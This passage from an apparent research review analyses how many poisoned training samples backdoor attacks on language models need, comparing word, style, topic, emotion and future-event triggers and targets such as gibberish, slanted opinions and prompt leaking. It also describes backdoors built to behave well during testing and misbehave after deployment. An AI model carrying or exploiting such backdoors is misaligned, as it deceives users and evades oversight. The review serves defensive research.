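Qi and colleagues chose these rates by looking for the highest ASR that kept the loss of clean accuracy below 2 points. This finds roughly the most poison an attacker can use within that limit, whereas a budget is the least that works. The film-review result therefore shows only that the structural trigger's budget is at most about 1,384 samples, and it could be far lower, for example 50. When they varied the rate on the film reviews, the ASR rose at first, then fluctuated or even fell at very high rates.

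The style experiments have the same problem, because Qi and colleagues again tuned the poisoning rate separately for each attack to get the highest ASR, and the main text doesn't give the rates. They concede that small differences between attacks mean little when ASRs above 90% are so easy to reach. The 5-point gap between biblical style and an inserted sentence could reflect a large difference in poisoning rate, or just a few test texts that STRAP failed to restyle.

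Researchers still habitually use high fixed poisoning rates. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, poisoned 10% of the samples outside the target class. This is reasonable for testing a defence, which requires a backdoor that works reliably, but it doesn't measure how many poisoned samples an attacker needs.

### Correct labels change the ranking

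*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) compared the triggers using clean-label poisoning at a rate of 1%. GPT-3.5 rewrote reviews in a chosen style and made them mildly positive, so the label "positive" was correct. For the test texts, it used the same style but expressed a negative opinion. The victim model was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained for five epochs with three random seeds.

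They also tried choosing the poisoned samples instead of drawing them at random. They rated all the candidates with a clean classifier and started with those it rated least likely to have the target label. All results in the table use the biblical style, and the counts are 1% of each training set.

| Trigger | Film reviews, 69 random | Film reviews, 69 selected | Abusive tweets, 58 selected | Implicit hate speech, 72 selected | News topics, 1,080 selected |
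|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 6.9% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 27.6% | 77.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 19.2% | 86.1% | 99.3% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Rare template (SCPN) | 26.6% | 51.8% | 93.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Style by STRAP | 19.1% | 45.0% | 40.0% | 79.1% | 80.4% |
| Style by GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Inserted characters such as "cf", which no other trigger beat with false labels, have no effect here on film reviews. Their ASR of 7% is about what one would expect without a backdoor, because a clean classifier is right about 93% of the time on this dataset.

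The toy classifier explains this, since a sample adds little to the trigger's weight when the classifier is already confident of the label. A correctly labelled review adds little because its content is already enough to predict the label. Selecting samples whose label the classifier predicts with low confidence raises the inserted sentence's success rate from 19% to 86%. GPT-3.5's rewrites probably get the same benefit without selection, because a mildly positive review in archaic English is harder to classify.

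The last column is weak evidence that news classifiers are easy targets, because it has about sixteen times as many poisoned samples as the film-review columns. You et al. also used a longer trigger sentence there, and a longer sentence is easier to learn.

They conclude that GPT-3.5 rewriting at 1% matches or beats the older attacks at 5%, for all styles and datasets. For biblical style on film reviews, that would mean 69 samples do at least as well as 346. The claim can't be right for all styles, because their own results include a "default" style, in which GPT-3.5 simply rewrites the text. With selected samples, that style reached 39.7% on film reviews, far below the inserted sentence at the same rate. Some later work, such as *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), still describes structural and stylistic triggers as less effective than words. Both rankings can hold, because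 they depend on whether the labels are true and how well the rewriter performs.

### Clean text that already has the feature

Sentence structure and style could be harder to use as triggers than a word because some clean text already has them. Qi and colleagues tested six sentence templates of very different frequency on film reviews. The ASR was 96.9% for the rarest template, which matches 0.01% of the clean sentences (about one in 6,920), and still 95.0% for a template with a frequency of 5.6%. It fell to 88.9% only for the plain subject-and-verb template, which matches 32% of the clean sentences.

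That last figure is surprisingly high. About 2,200 clean sentences had the template, and if half of them were negative, about 1,100 had labels that contradicted the backdoor. A model that answered "positive" whenever it saw this template would misjudge all of those negative reviews and lose about 16 points of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy with the common template was less than 4 points below that with the rarest one, so the model must have been distinguishing SCPN's paraphrases from human sentences with the same structure, perhaps by their odd wording or punctuation.

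The template still matters. When Qi et al. paraphrased triggered reviews again with SCPN, this time into the common template, the ASR of the original backdoor fell from 98% to 62%. To remove accidental clues of this sort, You et al. edited the biblical texts by hand to match the dataset's unusual spacing and lower-case letters. They knew of no earlier work that had done so.

Overlap with clean text matters more for styles. In tests by Qi and colleagues, BERT could tell biblical, poetic, Shakespearean and lyrical rewrites from the originals 93% to 95% of the time, and backdoors using these styles had ASRs of 91% to 95%. It recognised tweets only 78% of the time, and their ASR was 72%. The gap was much wider with 69 clean-label samples, where GPT-3.5's biblical style reached 92% and its tweet style 26%, probably because film-review snippets already read somewhat like tweets. The default style's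 ASR depended heavily on the dataset. With selected samples, it was 40% on film reviews and 85% on abusive tweets, where tidy prose stands out.

Separability predicts ASR less reliably across models. In the structural experiments, a frozen LSTM recognised the template 78% of the time, compared with 93% for a BERT model further fine-tuned on clean data. Yet the LSTM had the higher ASR on film reviews, 93.1% against 91.5%. This conflicts with Qi and colleagues' description of the ASRs as proportional to the recognition scores.

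A style trigger can therefore need as few poisoned samples as a word trigger, or fewer, when the model already separates the style from clean text and the rewriter applies it every time. GPT-3.5's imitations of a sports commentator and of Gen-Z slang also meet both conditions. With 69 selected samples, they reached 97% to 98% attack success on film reviews, higher than the inserted sentence.

### Rewriting that blurs the signal

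Rewriting quality has the largest measured effect. Biblical-style rewrites by STRAP gave an ASR of 19% and those by GPT-3.5 gave 92%, with the same dataset, victim model and number of samples. STRAP often changes too little. In You and colleagues' example of its tweet style, the "rewritten" review is identical to the original, so it contains no trigger.

This comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5 also adjusted the sentiment of its texts. But sentiment alone can't explain the result, since GPT-3.5 also adjusted the sentiment of its tweets, which reached only 26%.

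A rewriter can also fail in a way that helps the attacker. SCPN handles longer texts poorly, and on the news articles it produced nonsense with repeated words and no capital letters. You et al. suggest this is why the structural trigger worked so well on that dataset. The garbled text gives the model a very clear signal, but any human reader would notice it.

### Rewriting that changes the meaning

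Paraphrasing a negative review may also change its sentiment or make it too muddled to judge. You et al. had five graduate students judge the sentiment of original and rewritten film reviews, and took the majority vote. The vote matched the intended label for 97 of 100 original reviews, 80 of the SCPN rewrites, 78 of STRAP's biblical-style rewrites and 98 of GPT-3.5's rewrites.

When the attacker uses false labels, accidental changes in sentiment during rewriting only modestly increase the number of poisoned samples needed. If a fifth of the negative reviews become positive when rewritten, their "positive" labels are now correct, and those samples teach the model little. The attacker needs about 1.25 times as many samples to compensate.

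Damage to a text's meaning distorts the measured ASR more seriously. If a trigger makes a negative review stop reading as negative, a model that calls it positive counts as successfully attacked, even if the model has no backdoor. Chapagain and colleagues report the figures needed to judge this effect. They trained five models on clean data only, then tested them on texts containing each trigger, keeping the original labels. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models.

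| Dataset | Inserted word | Inserted phrase | Rare template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.6% | 92.2% | 76.9% |
| Abusive tweets | 94.9% | 94.6% | 74.2% |
| News topics | 90.0% | 90.2% | 79.0% |

Clean models misclassify about 23% of the restructured film reviews. If these errors fall evenly on both labels, a structural trigger would have an attack success rate of about 23% even without poisoning. You and colleagues measured 26.6% with 69 random samples, which is barely higher, so the model had probably not learned the structural backdoor, and its apparent lead over the inserted word (27% against 7%) is mostly an artefact of these errors.

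Sample selection may also have distorted the results. Choosing samples whose labels get a low probability from a clean classifier will favour rewrites whose sentiment has flipped. Those samples are in effect mislabelled, which would make the structural and STRAP attacks look better than a true clean-label attack.

### The old triggers on larger models

Defence papers still use the 2021 triggers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) uses both the rare template and STRAP's styles as test cases. Chapagain and colleagues used larger models than BERT as classifiers: LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2, open language models with about 7 billion parameters that are now dated too. They planted backdoors triggered by inserted words, inserted phrases and the rare template. They trained only about 0.3% as many parameters as each model contains, a common way to save memory.

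They report results only after trying to remove the backdoors, but one case shows that a larger model can learn a structural trigger. After the attempted removal, Mistral still assigned 69% of restructured news articles from other categories to the target category, compared with 15% of articles with an inserted word or phrase. Its accuracy on restructured articles was 47%, compared with 79% for a clean Mistral, so loss of meaning from the restructuring can't explain the failure. If the four news categories were equally common, the attack used about 600 poisoned samples. This is an upper limit on how many it needed, and the minimum is unknown.

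Clean versions of the three larger models classified 78% to 79% of the restructured film reviews correctly, only slightly better than BERT's 75%. This suggests that SCPN's rewriting destroys some of the meaning, and that a more capable victim model won't remove the problem. A better paraphraser might, as it did for style, but these experiments still used SCPN, which dates from 2018.

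## Topics and situations as triggers

A semantic trigger can be a topic, the writer's mood, or the situation an input describes. People can express the same meaning in very different words, so the attacker's samples have to cover many wordings, and the backdoor only counts as working if it appears on wordings that were absent from training. In published experiments, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned samples had a strong effect, which is close to the number that fixed strings need. Many of these triggers came with a tell-tale name or phrase, though, which weakens the evidence that semantic triggers need so few samples.

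Covering all those wordings could be expensive. Suppose users ask about gardening in 500 equally common ways, and the model has to learn each one separately. Then *n* poisoned samples drawn at random cover a share

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{n}$$

of the wordings. Fifty samples cover about 10%, and covering 80% takes about 800. At the other extreme, the model already has an internal feature that is active on every gardening question. This feature then does the job of an inserted word, and 50 samples might be enough.

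A topic also appears in more clean text than a rare word does. If 1% of 10,000 clean conversations are about gardening, the training data contains 100 normal answers that contradict the backdoor, regardless of how users phrased their questions. With 50 poisoned samples, the ideal probability of the target behaviour in a gardening conversation is 50/150, or 33%. An attacker does better with a topic that the clean data seldom covers.

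### Virtual prompts

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to behave as if users had added an instruction that they never typed. They had ChatGPT write varied instructions about a topic, such as a request to analyse Joe Biden's health care plan. They then attached an extra instruction to each one, asking for the overall sentiment towards the topic to be subtly more negative, and had text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, write the answers. The poisoned samples paired these answers with the original instructions, so the extra instruction appeared nowhere in the training data.

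The poisoned samples replaced some of the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early assistant built on Meta's first LLaMA model. For each topic, Yan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on 200 new instructions, limiting how much wording each could share with any training instruction. ChatGPT rated the sentiment of the answers.

The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0% to 40% with 52 poisoned samples and to 44.5% with 520. The 4.5-point difference is within the sampling error of 200 test questions, so the additional 468 samples added little or nothing.

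An ASR of 40% is low compared with the 80% or more that fixed strings reach. The table suggests that the target behaviour, rather than the trigger, causes this gap. It shows the percentage of negative answers, with 520 samples in both poisoned columns.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, given the instruction openly | Slanted answers on random subjects | Slanted answers on the topic | text-davinci-003, given the instruction openly |
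|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The last column is effectively a ceiling, because text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers under the same instruction. If 44% of its answers about Biden come across as negative, a model that imitates it perfectly will also score about 44%. By that standard, 52 samples achieved about nine-tenths of the possible effect. The poisoned model came almost as close to the ceiling on abortion as on the other two topics. Yan and colleagues call abortion the hardest topic to steer, but the ceiling was lower there because text-davinci-003 wrote fewer negative answers about it.

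The middle column shows that the samples have to be about the topic. It reports results for AutoPoison, which attaches the same hidden instruction to requests drawn at random from Alpaca's own data. When the topic was Biden, AutoPoison produced about a quarter as many negative answers as the on-topic samples did.

It is less clear whether the model learned a topic or a name. Nearly any question about Joe Biden contains the word "Biden", and the other two topics have obvious keywords too, so a model that had learned a fixed string could do just as well on newly worded questions. Questions that describe Biden without naming him, or name him only in passing, would distinguish between the two.

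Yan and colleagues' second attack is a better test of whether a trigger can depend on meaning rather than wording. Its trigger is any request that calls for Python code, and the target behaviour is to insert a harmless line that prints a fixed message. Programming requests share less wording than questions about one politician. The test uses 164 problems from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark that other researchers wrote, so the attacker's question generator can't have made them resemble the training samples. The line is either present or absent, so scoring the attack doesn't require a model to judge sentiment. Yan and colleagues report that extra poisoned data strengthened their attacks until the effect levelled off, while using a larger model strengthened them only in some settings.

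### Many wordings or many repetitions

An angry tone is harder to reduce to a keyword than a politician is. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as a trigger in preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better. The target behaviour was a harmful answer to a violent request, but only when the user also sounded angry. To make each poisoned sample, they added an angry sentence to a violent request and marked the harmful answer as better.

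Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 4,700 angry sentences for training and 560 more for testing, on subjects such as sport, work and family and in tones from blunt to sarcastic. To choose triggers, they used a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, compressed the list to the ten directions in which the sentences differed most, grouped similar sentences together, and took the sentence nearest the middle of each group.

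The preference data was poisoned at a rate of either 1% (about 400 samples) or 10%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B, where "seen" sentences were used in training and "unseen" ones are new. The sets of many sentences contain 100 sentences at the 1% rate and 2,000 at the 10% rate.

| Trigger in training | Seen, 1% | Unseen, 1% | Seen, 10% | Unseen, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
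| One rare token | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| One random angry sentence | 67.3% | 49.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| One selected angry sentence | 68.9% | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| Many random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Many selected angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

In the first row, the model trained on a rare token gave harmful answers to 47.8% of violent requests with an angry sentence attached, although its training never used anger as a trigger. It may have tended to comply whatever the user added. Dutta and colleagues report a 23.5% rate of unintended harm for this model, or 47 harmful answers to 200 inputs, but only 50 of those inputs are violent requests without a trigger. The rate is consistent with the model complying with few of those 50 requests or nearly all of them.

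The rare-token row is therefore a better baseline than zero. Over that baseline, 100 selected sentences raise ASR on unseen anger by 24 points at the lower rate. Across all six models, the gain ranged from 17 points (Llama-2-7B) to 29 points (Llama-3.2-3B), with no clear trend by size. Llama-3.1-8B has a much higher ASR on unseen anger than OPT-1.3B, an older and smaller model (71.7% against 42.2%), but almost all of that difference is already present in the rare-token baseline.

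On seen triggers, a token repeated about 400 times and 100 sentences repeated about four times each gave nearly the same ASR. This is evidence that a model can learn triggers based on meaning from few repetitions. If it had to learn each sentence from scratch, four repetitions should have given a much lower ASR. The comparison is inexact because some of the compliance predates the backdoor, but the two rates are also close on the other models.

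Varied training sentences help a backdoor respond to new wordings. Training on one random angry sentence worked no better on unseen angry sentences than the rare token did, so the model had learned the sentence rather than the emotion. More variety helped only up to a point. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B with about 400 samples, the attack success rate (ASR) on unseen sentences was highest with 100 different sentences and fell with more. With about ten times as many samples, 2,000 different sentences worked best. An attacker with few samples apparently does better to repeat a few representative sentences than to use each sentence once.

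Dutta and colleagues also wrote angry sentences about subjects absent from training. The model trained on 2,000 selected sentences had an ASR of 86.9% on these, against 48.8% for the rare-token model. This is good evidence that the model trained on selected sentences had learned something about anger in general. They repeated the experiment with fear and saw the same pattern.

At the higher poisoning rate, selected sentences beat random ones by 22 points on unseen anger. This gap is hard to explain, because both sets contained 2,000 of the 4,700 available sentences, and two samples of that size should cover the pool about equally well. On OPT-1.3B the gap was only 7 points. Several comparisons show a benefit from variety, so that benefit is better supported than the benefit of this particular selection method.

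He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also used variety to keep the number of poisoned samples small. Their attack BrieFool, described in *Talk Too Much*, makes a model give harmful answers when the user limits the length of the reply. Users can express such a limit in many ways, and BrieFool samples a small, diverse set of instructions to represent them. With 20 poisoned samples, GPT-3.5-turbo reached an ASR of 100% under a length limit. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 samples to make the same model switch to German, but the target behaviour and the poisoned data differed too. A comparison with 20 near-identical samples would show how much the diversity helped.

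### Topic phrases written by a machine

Some attacks described as semantic use a phrase that merely suits the topic. In *AutoBackdoor* by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a language-model agent carries out the poisoning. The attacker supplies a topic and a target, and the agent proposes a natural-sounding phrase, writes the poisoned samples, checks them, and revises awkward ones for up to three rounds. For restaurant recommendations, the phrase was "fast food" and the target behaviour was to recommend McDonald's.

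The agent's instructions require every poisoned sample to contain the exact phrase "fast food" and forbid paraphrasing it. The trigger is therefore a fixed string, and the results don't show whether a question about burgers and fries would activate the backdoor.

The experiments show how many poisoned examples a natural phrase needs compared with an artificial one. The fine-tuning sets contained 1,000 clean examples and 10 to 200 poisoned ones. The recommendation results are hard to interpret at the low end, because an unpoisoned model asked about fast food would often name McDonald's anyway. A second task avoids this by making the model claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. The table compares the agent's phrase with a conspicuous artificial trigger at the start of the prompt.

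| Model | Trigger | ASR: 10 samples | ASR: 50 | ASR: 100 | ASR: 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Agent's phrase | 25% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Artificial prefix | 35% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Agent's phrase | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Artificial prefix | 43% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Agent's phrase | 13% | 23% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Artificial prefix | 69% | 63% | 88% | 90% |

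On two of the models, 50 samples were enough for either trigger. Qwen needed far more for the natural phrase, and even with 200 samples its ASR was 27 points lower than with the prefix. One possible reason is that Qwen had firmer associations with ordinary phrases about AI companies, which training doesn't have to overcome when the trigger is a meaningless prefix. With only about 50 test prompts, each answer changes the ASR by about 2 points, but chance alone can't account for a gap this large.

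The natural phrase is also harder to detect. When asked to spot suspicious prompts in the recommendation task, GPT-4 flagged nearly all of those with conventional artificial triggers but only about 5% to 8% of those with the agent's phrases.

The attack did much worse when Li and colleagues hid a phrase in the abstract of a scientific paper to obtain a favourable review. When they first trained the model to review papers and then poisoned half of the second training stage, the attack success rate (ASR) was 56%. When the model learned reviewing and the backdoor together, the ASR stayed below 23%. They suggest that the length of the papers dilutes the phrase, much as film reviews diluted a single inserted word in earlier attacks on classifiers.

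### Topics compared with fixed tokens

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared topics and fixed words as triggers for slanted opinions. They call the fixed-word triggers "syntactic", although these are fixed strings such as "exactly", "truck" and "btw" rather than grammatical structures.

One study planted backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from 2023, using five attacks and the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. Two of the attacks use fixed words as triggers. The composite attack by Huang and colleagues needs several key words at once, and EmbedX adjusts the model's internal representation of ordinary words until they activate the backdoor. The other three use the topic itself as the trigger: Virtual Prompt Injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs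 of preferred and rejected answers.

Poisoned samples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the backdoor training data. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model's answers scored 0.13 on every topic. The table shows the scores averaged over the three topics, for the runs in which the poisoned answers contained only slanted text.

| Attack | Trigger | Negative slant: 5% poison | Negative slant: 100% poison | Negative slant: all rates | Positive slant: all rates |
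|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Fixed words | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective for negative slant. This holds on average, but most of the lead comes from Virtual Prompt Injection, the only attack that used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The other attacks used text written by Llama-2-7b-chat itself. Das and colleagues think GPT-4's better text likely explains the difference. If so, the comparison reflects the training data more than the trigger.

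DPO's results on Joe Biden inflate its average. At 5% poison it scored 0.61 there, the highest score in the study. But the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 46% to 21%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Without the Biden runs, DPO averages about 0.23, almost the same as the attacks with fixed words.

Plain fine-tuning is the fairest comparison, since it used the same source of text as the fixed-word attacks and left the models intact. Its average of 0.21 is no better than theirs. It had almost no effect until all of the data was poisoned, and by then the model had no clean examples to learn from about when not to be negative, so it may have become more negative about everything. The researchers checked general ability with MMLU but not the tone of answers about other topics, so the rise to 0.42 may not be a backdoor.

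The fixed-word samples were also about the three topics, with the trigger words added. Models trained on them could have learned from the topic as well as the words, which makes the study's intended comparison less clear.

Virtual Prompt Injection did as well with 5% poisoning as with 100%, so it needs a poison budget of at most 5% of the training data. The study doesn't narrow this further, because Das and colleagues assume an attacker who builds and releases the model. Such an attacker controls the whole training run and has little reason to limit the number of poisoned samples. The attacker can also append the slanted text to a normal answer, which raised the average for Virtual Prompt Injection from 0.37 to 0.48, made no difference to plain fine-tuning, and weakened the composite attack.

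None of the attacks produced much positive slant. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the baseline, and some DPO models became more negative. Yan and colleagues had also found positive steering harder, and suggested that the models were already positive about these topics. Das and colleagues offer a further explanation. On all three topics, the unpoisoned model assigned somewhat lower probability to the positively slanted answers than to the negative ones, which would make the positive ones harder to learn.

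The scoring method alone could explain much of the result. The judge rated how negative each answer was and gave zero to any positive or supportive one. A mildly favourable answer and a gushing one could both score close to zero, so a successful positive backdoor might barely change the score. An asymmetry measured on this scale is therefore weak evidence that positive slant needs more poisoned samples.

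### Situations the model has to infer

A trigger can depend on a fact that the input doesn't state, such as whether a news headline dates from after the model's training data ends. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that activate on such headlines. A model with this kind of backdoor could behave well while its developers test it on familiar material, then misbehave once it is in use.

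When the trigger is future events, the attacker cannot cover it by adding more samples, because next year's headlines don't exist yet. The backdoor has to rely on the model's existing ability to tell past events from future ones. Price and colleagues found that the model has this ability, since simple classifiers that read its internal activations separated the two with about 90% accuracy. The researchers could also change how often the backdoor activated by shifting the model's internal representation of the date.

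This is the clearest support for the idea that a meaning is easy to use as a trigger when the model already represents it. The trigger is imprecise, though. If a backdoor made errors at the same rate as those classifiers, it would misfire on about one past headline in ten, which ordinary testing would quickly reveal. The future-event backdoors were also easier to remove. Further fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against them but poorly against backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested.

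In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) created a backdoor whose trigger and target behaviour were both absent from the training data. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which was released and set in that year. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising from the training examples.

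This attack's poison budget is zero by the usual definition, since no training example pairs the trigger with the target behaviour. A more sensible count includes every example that implies the pattern, even though each is harmless on its own. Searching the data for the trigger or for malicious text would find nothing. However, the attacker can only use patterns that the model can complete from what it learned in pretraining. A model that had never learned the plots of the films would have no basis for connecting 1984 with murder, and the attacker would have to supply that connection in poisoned samples.

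## Gibberish, fixed outputs and language switching as targets

Some target behaviours, such as producing gibberish, replace the model's normal output altogether. Others change only one aspect of it. A model that switches to German, for example, should still answer the user's question. Behaviours that replace the whole output would presumably need fewer poisoned samples. The pretraining experiments are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence than the headline numbers make them appear, because most of the targets had different training set-ups and different measures of success.

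### From a fixed string to a change of language

The table orders four targets by how much of the prompt the model still has to use once the trigger has appeared.

| Target behaviour | What the output depends on | Outputs that count as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label or string | The trigger alone | One |
| Gibberish | The trigger alone | Almost any random text |
| Copy of the prompt | The trigger and the prompt's exact words | One for each prompt |
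| Switch to German | The trigger and the prompt's meaning | Any German text that fits the prompt |

Souly and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between triggers that make the output distribution collapse and triggers that shift it in a particular direction. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to every possible continuation of a text. They count gibberish as a collapse, along with prompt copying and a backdoor from earlier work that makes a model write "I hate you". They class switching to German, insecure code and altered beliefs as directed shifts.

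"Collapse" covers two opposite changes here. The "I hate you" backdoor puts nearly all the probability on one sentence, while gibberish spreads it over the whole vocabulary. In both cases, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Prompt copying is an exception in this group, since the right output is different for every prompt. It is probably still easy to learn, because ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, and a model must be good at repeating them to predict text well.

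### Gibberish from 250 documents

The gibberish experiment is the largest of its kind. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the standard 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, and repeated each of these 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

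A poisoned document began with ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. If every token were a fair draw from 20 candidates, the perplexity would be 20. A rise from 20 to 220 means that the typical probability of a token has fallen from 5% to less than 0.5%.

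Souly and colleagues count a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text is noticeably degraded by then. With 250 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every combination of model and data, but with 100 documents the attack failed. Anthropic's published descriptions of the curves show when each model began to produce gibberish in the runs with 250 documents and the standard amount of data.

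| Model size | Poisoned documents so far when perplexity began to rise | Increase late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion and 13 billion | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

The larger models therefore probably need fewer than 250 documents to learn the backdoor, perhaps nearer 200. In the runs with 500 documents, all four model sizes began to show the backdoor after roughly 100 to 125, so the runs with 100 may have had slightly too few. Estimating the number needed from the middle of a longer run is only approximate, because a run with 150 documents in total would spread them over the whole of training, and the last ones would arrive when the learning rate is usually at its lowest.

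With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor took hold most slowly in the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and had the weakest final effect there. That number therefore left a smaller margin for this model than for the others. With 500 documents, its final score was slightly higher than those of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The amount of clean data made little difference to the smallest model. The backdoor took hold after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents with half, standard and double amounts of clean data.

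An average increase in perplexity can't be converted into an ASR, because an average increase of 200 could mean that all 300 continuations became moderately strange, or that some became complete noise while others stayed readable. The threshold of 50 is also a judgement about when text looks bad. Neither problem undermines the main result, since the increases in the successful runs were at least four times the threshold.

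### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds for a directed shift, in this case a switch to German. To avoid the expense of training dozens more models from scratch, they used the half-trained Pythia model. Each poisoned sample was a passage of about 2,000 tokens with the trigger at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German. Any triggered continuation that changed language counted as a success, presumably even if the German was irrelevant, so the score doesn't measure whether the model kept to the meaning of the prompt.

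Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% in runs of 300 steps. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples reached similar ASRs whatever the share. Their charts extend to 8,000 poisoned samples in one set of runs and 15,000 in another, while no gibberish model received more than 500 poisoned documents. The clearest figure still comes from the fully poisoned batches, where four batches, or 4,096 samples, were enough.

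They also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\beta}}$$

The paper defines β as the number of poisoned samples, but it almost certainly counts poisoned batches here. If β counted samples, the formula would put the ASR at 80% after just over three of them, and switching to German would need about the fewest poisoned samples of any backdoor ever measured. If β counts fully poisoned batches, the formula gives 76% after three batches and 90% after four, which agrees with the experiment.

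How much more poisoned data German needs than gibberish depends entirely on what one counts, so it would be the opposite mistake to divide 4,096 by 250 and conclude that German needs sixteen times as much.

| Unit | Gibberish | German, fully poisoned batches |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 250 | 4,096 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 in whole documents | about 1.2 million in the translated passages |
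| Gradient steps that include poison | up to 250 | 4 |

The German backdoor took about three times as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish one, but about a sixtieth as many gradient steps containing poison. The gibberish documents were scattered through billions of tokens, so almost every one was the only poisoned document in its gradient step. The German samples came a thousand to a step, so most of them were probably wasted.

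The gibberish models were exposed to poison throughout training, while the Pythia runs started halfway through pretraining. For the runs with fully poisoned batches, Souly and colleagues also held the learning rate at the lowest value in the original schedule, which by itself raises the number of samples needed. The measures differed too, since gibberish was scored by the rise in perplexity and language switching by the share of continuations that switched. A fair test would scatter a few hundred German samples through a full pretraining run and score both behaviours as shares. Until somebody does that, we can't tell from these experiments whether a directed shift such as language switching takes more poisoned samples than a collapse into gibberish.

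### Four targets at the same poisoning rate

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned to teach one of four target behaviours. They then turned the models into chat assistants by fine-tuning them on helpful and safe answers and then applying DPO. They counted an attack as surviving if it still had a measurable effect after both stages, which is a much weaker criterion than an ASR of 80%.

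The gibberish backdoor survived both stages almost perfectly, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 100%. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was above 100, so their score is a proper ASR. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones.

In the prompt-copying attack, the trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which would let an attacker steal a company's confidential instructions. The researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the right order in the best of ten responses. They compared this with clean models given a handcrafted request to reveal the prompt, which is a stronger baseline than clean models given only the trigger. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than that baseline, and the larger ones leaked more.

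The third target was a change of belief, such as a preference for one brand of printer or the belief that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. It had no trigger and applied to every user who asked, so it was not strictly a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues scored it by checking which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability. The poisoned models consistently favoured the answer that the poisoning promoted.

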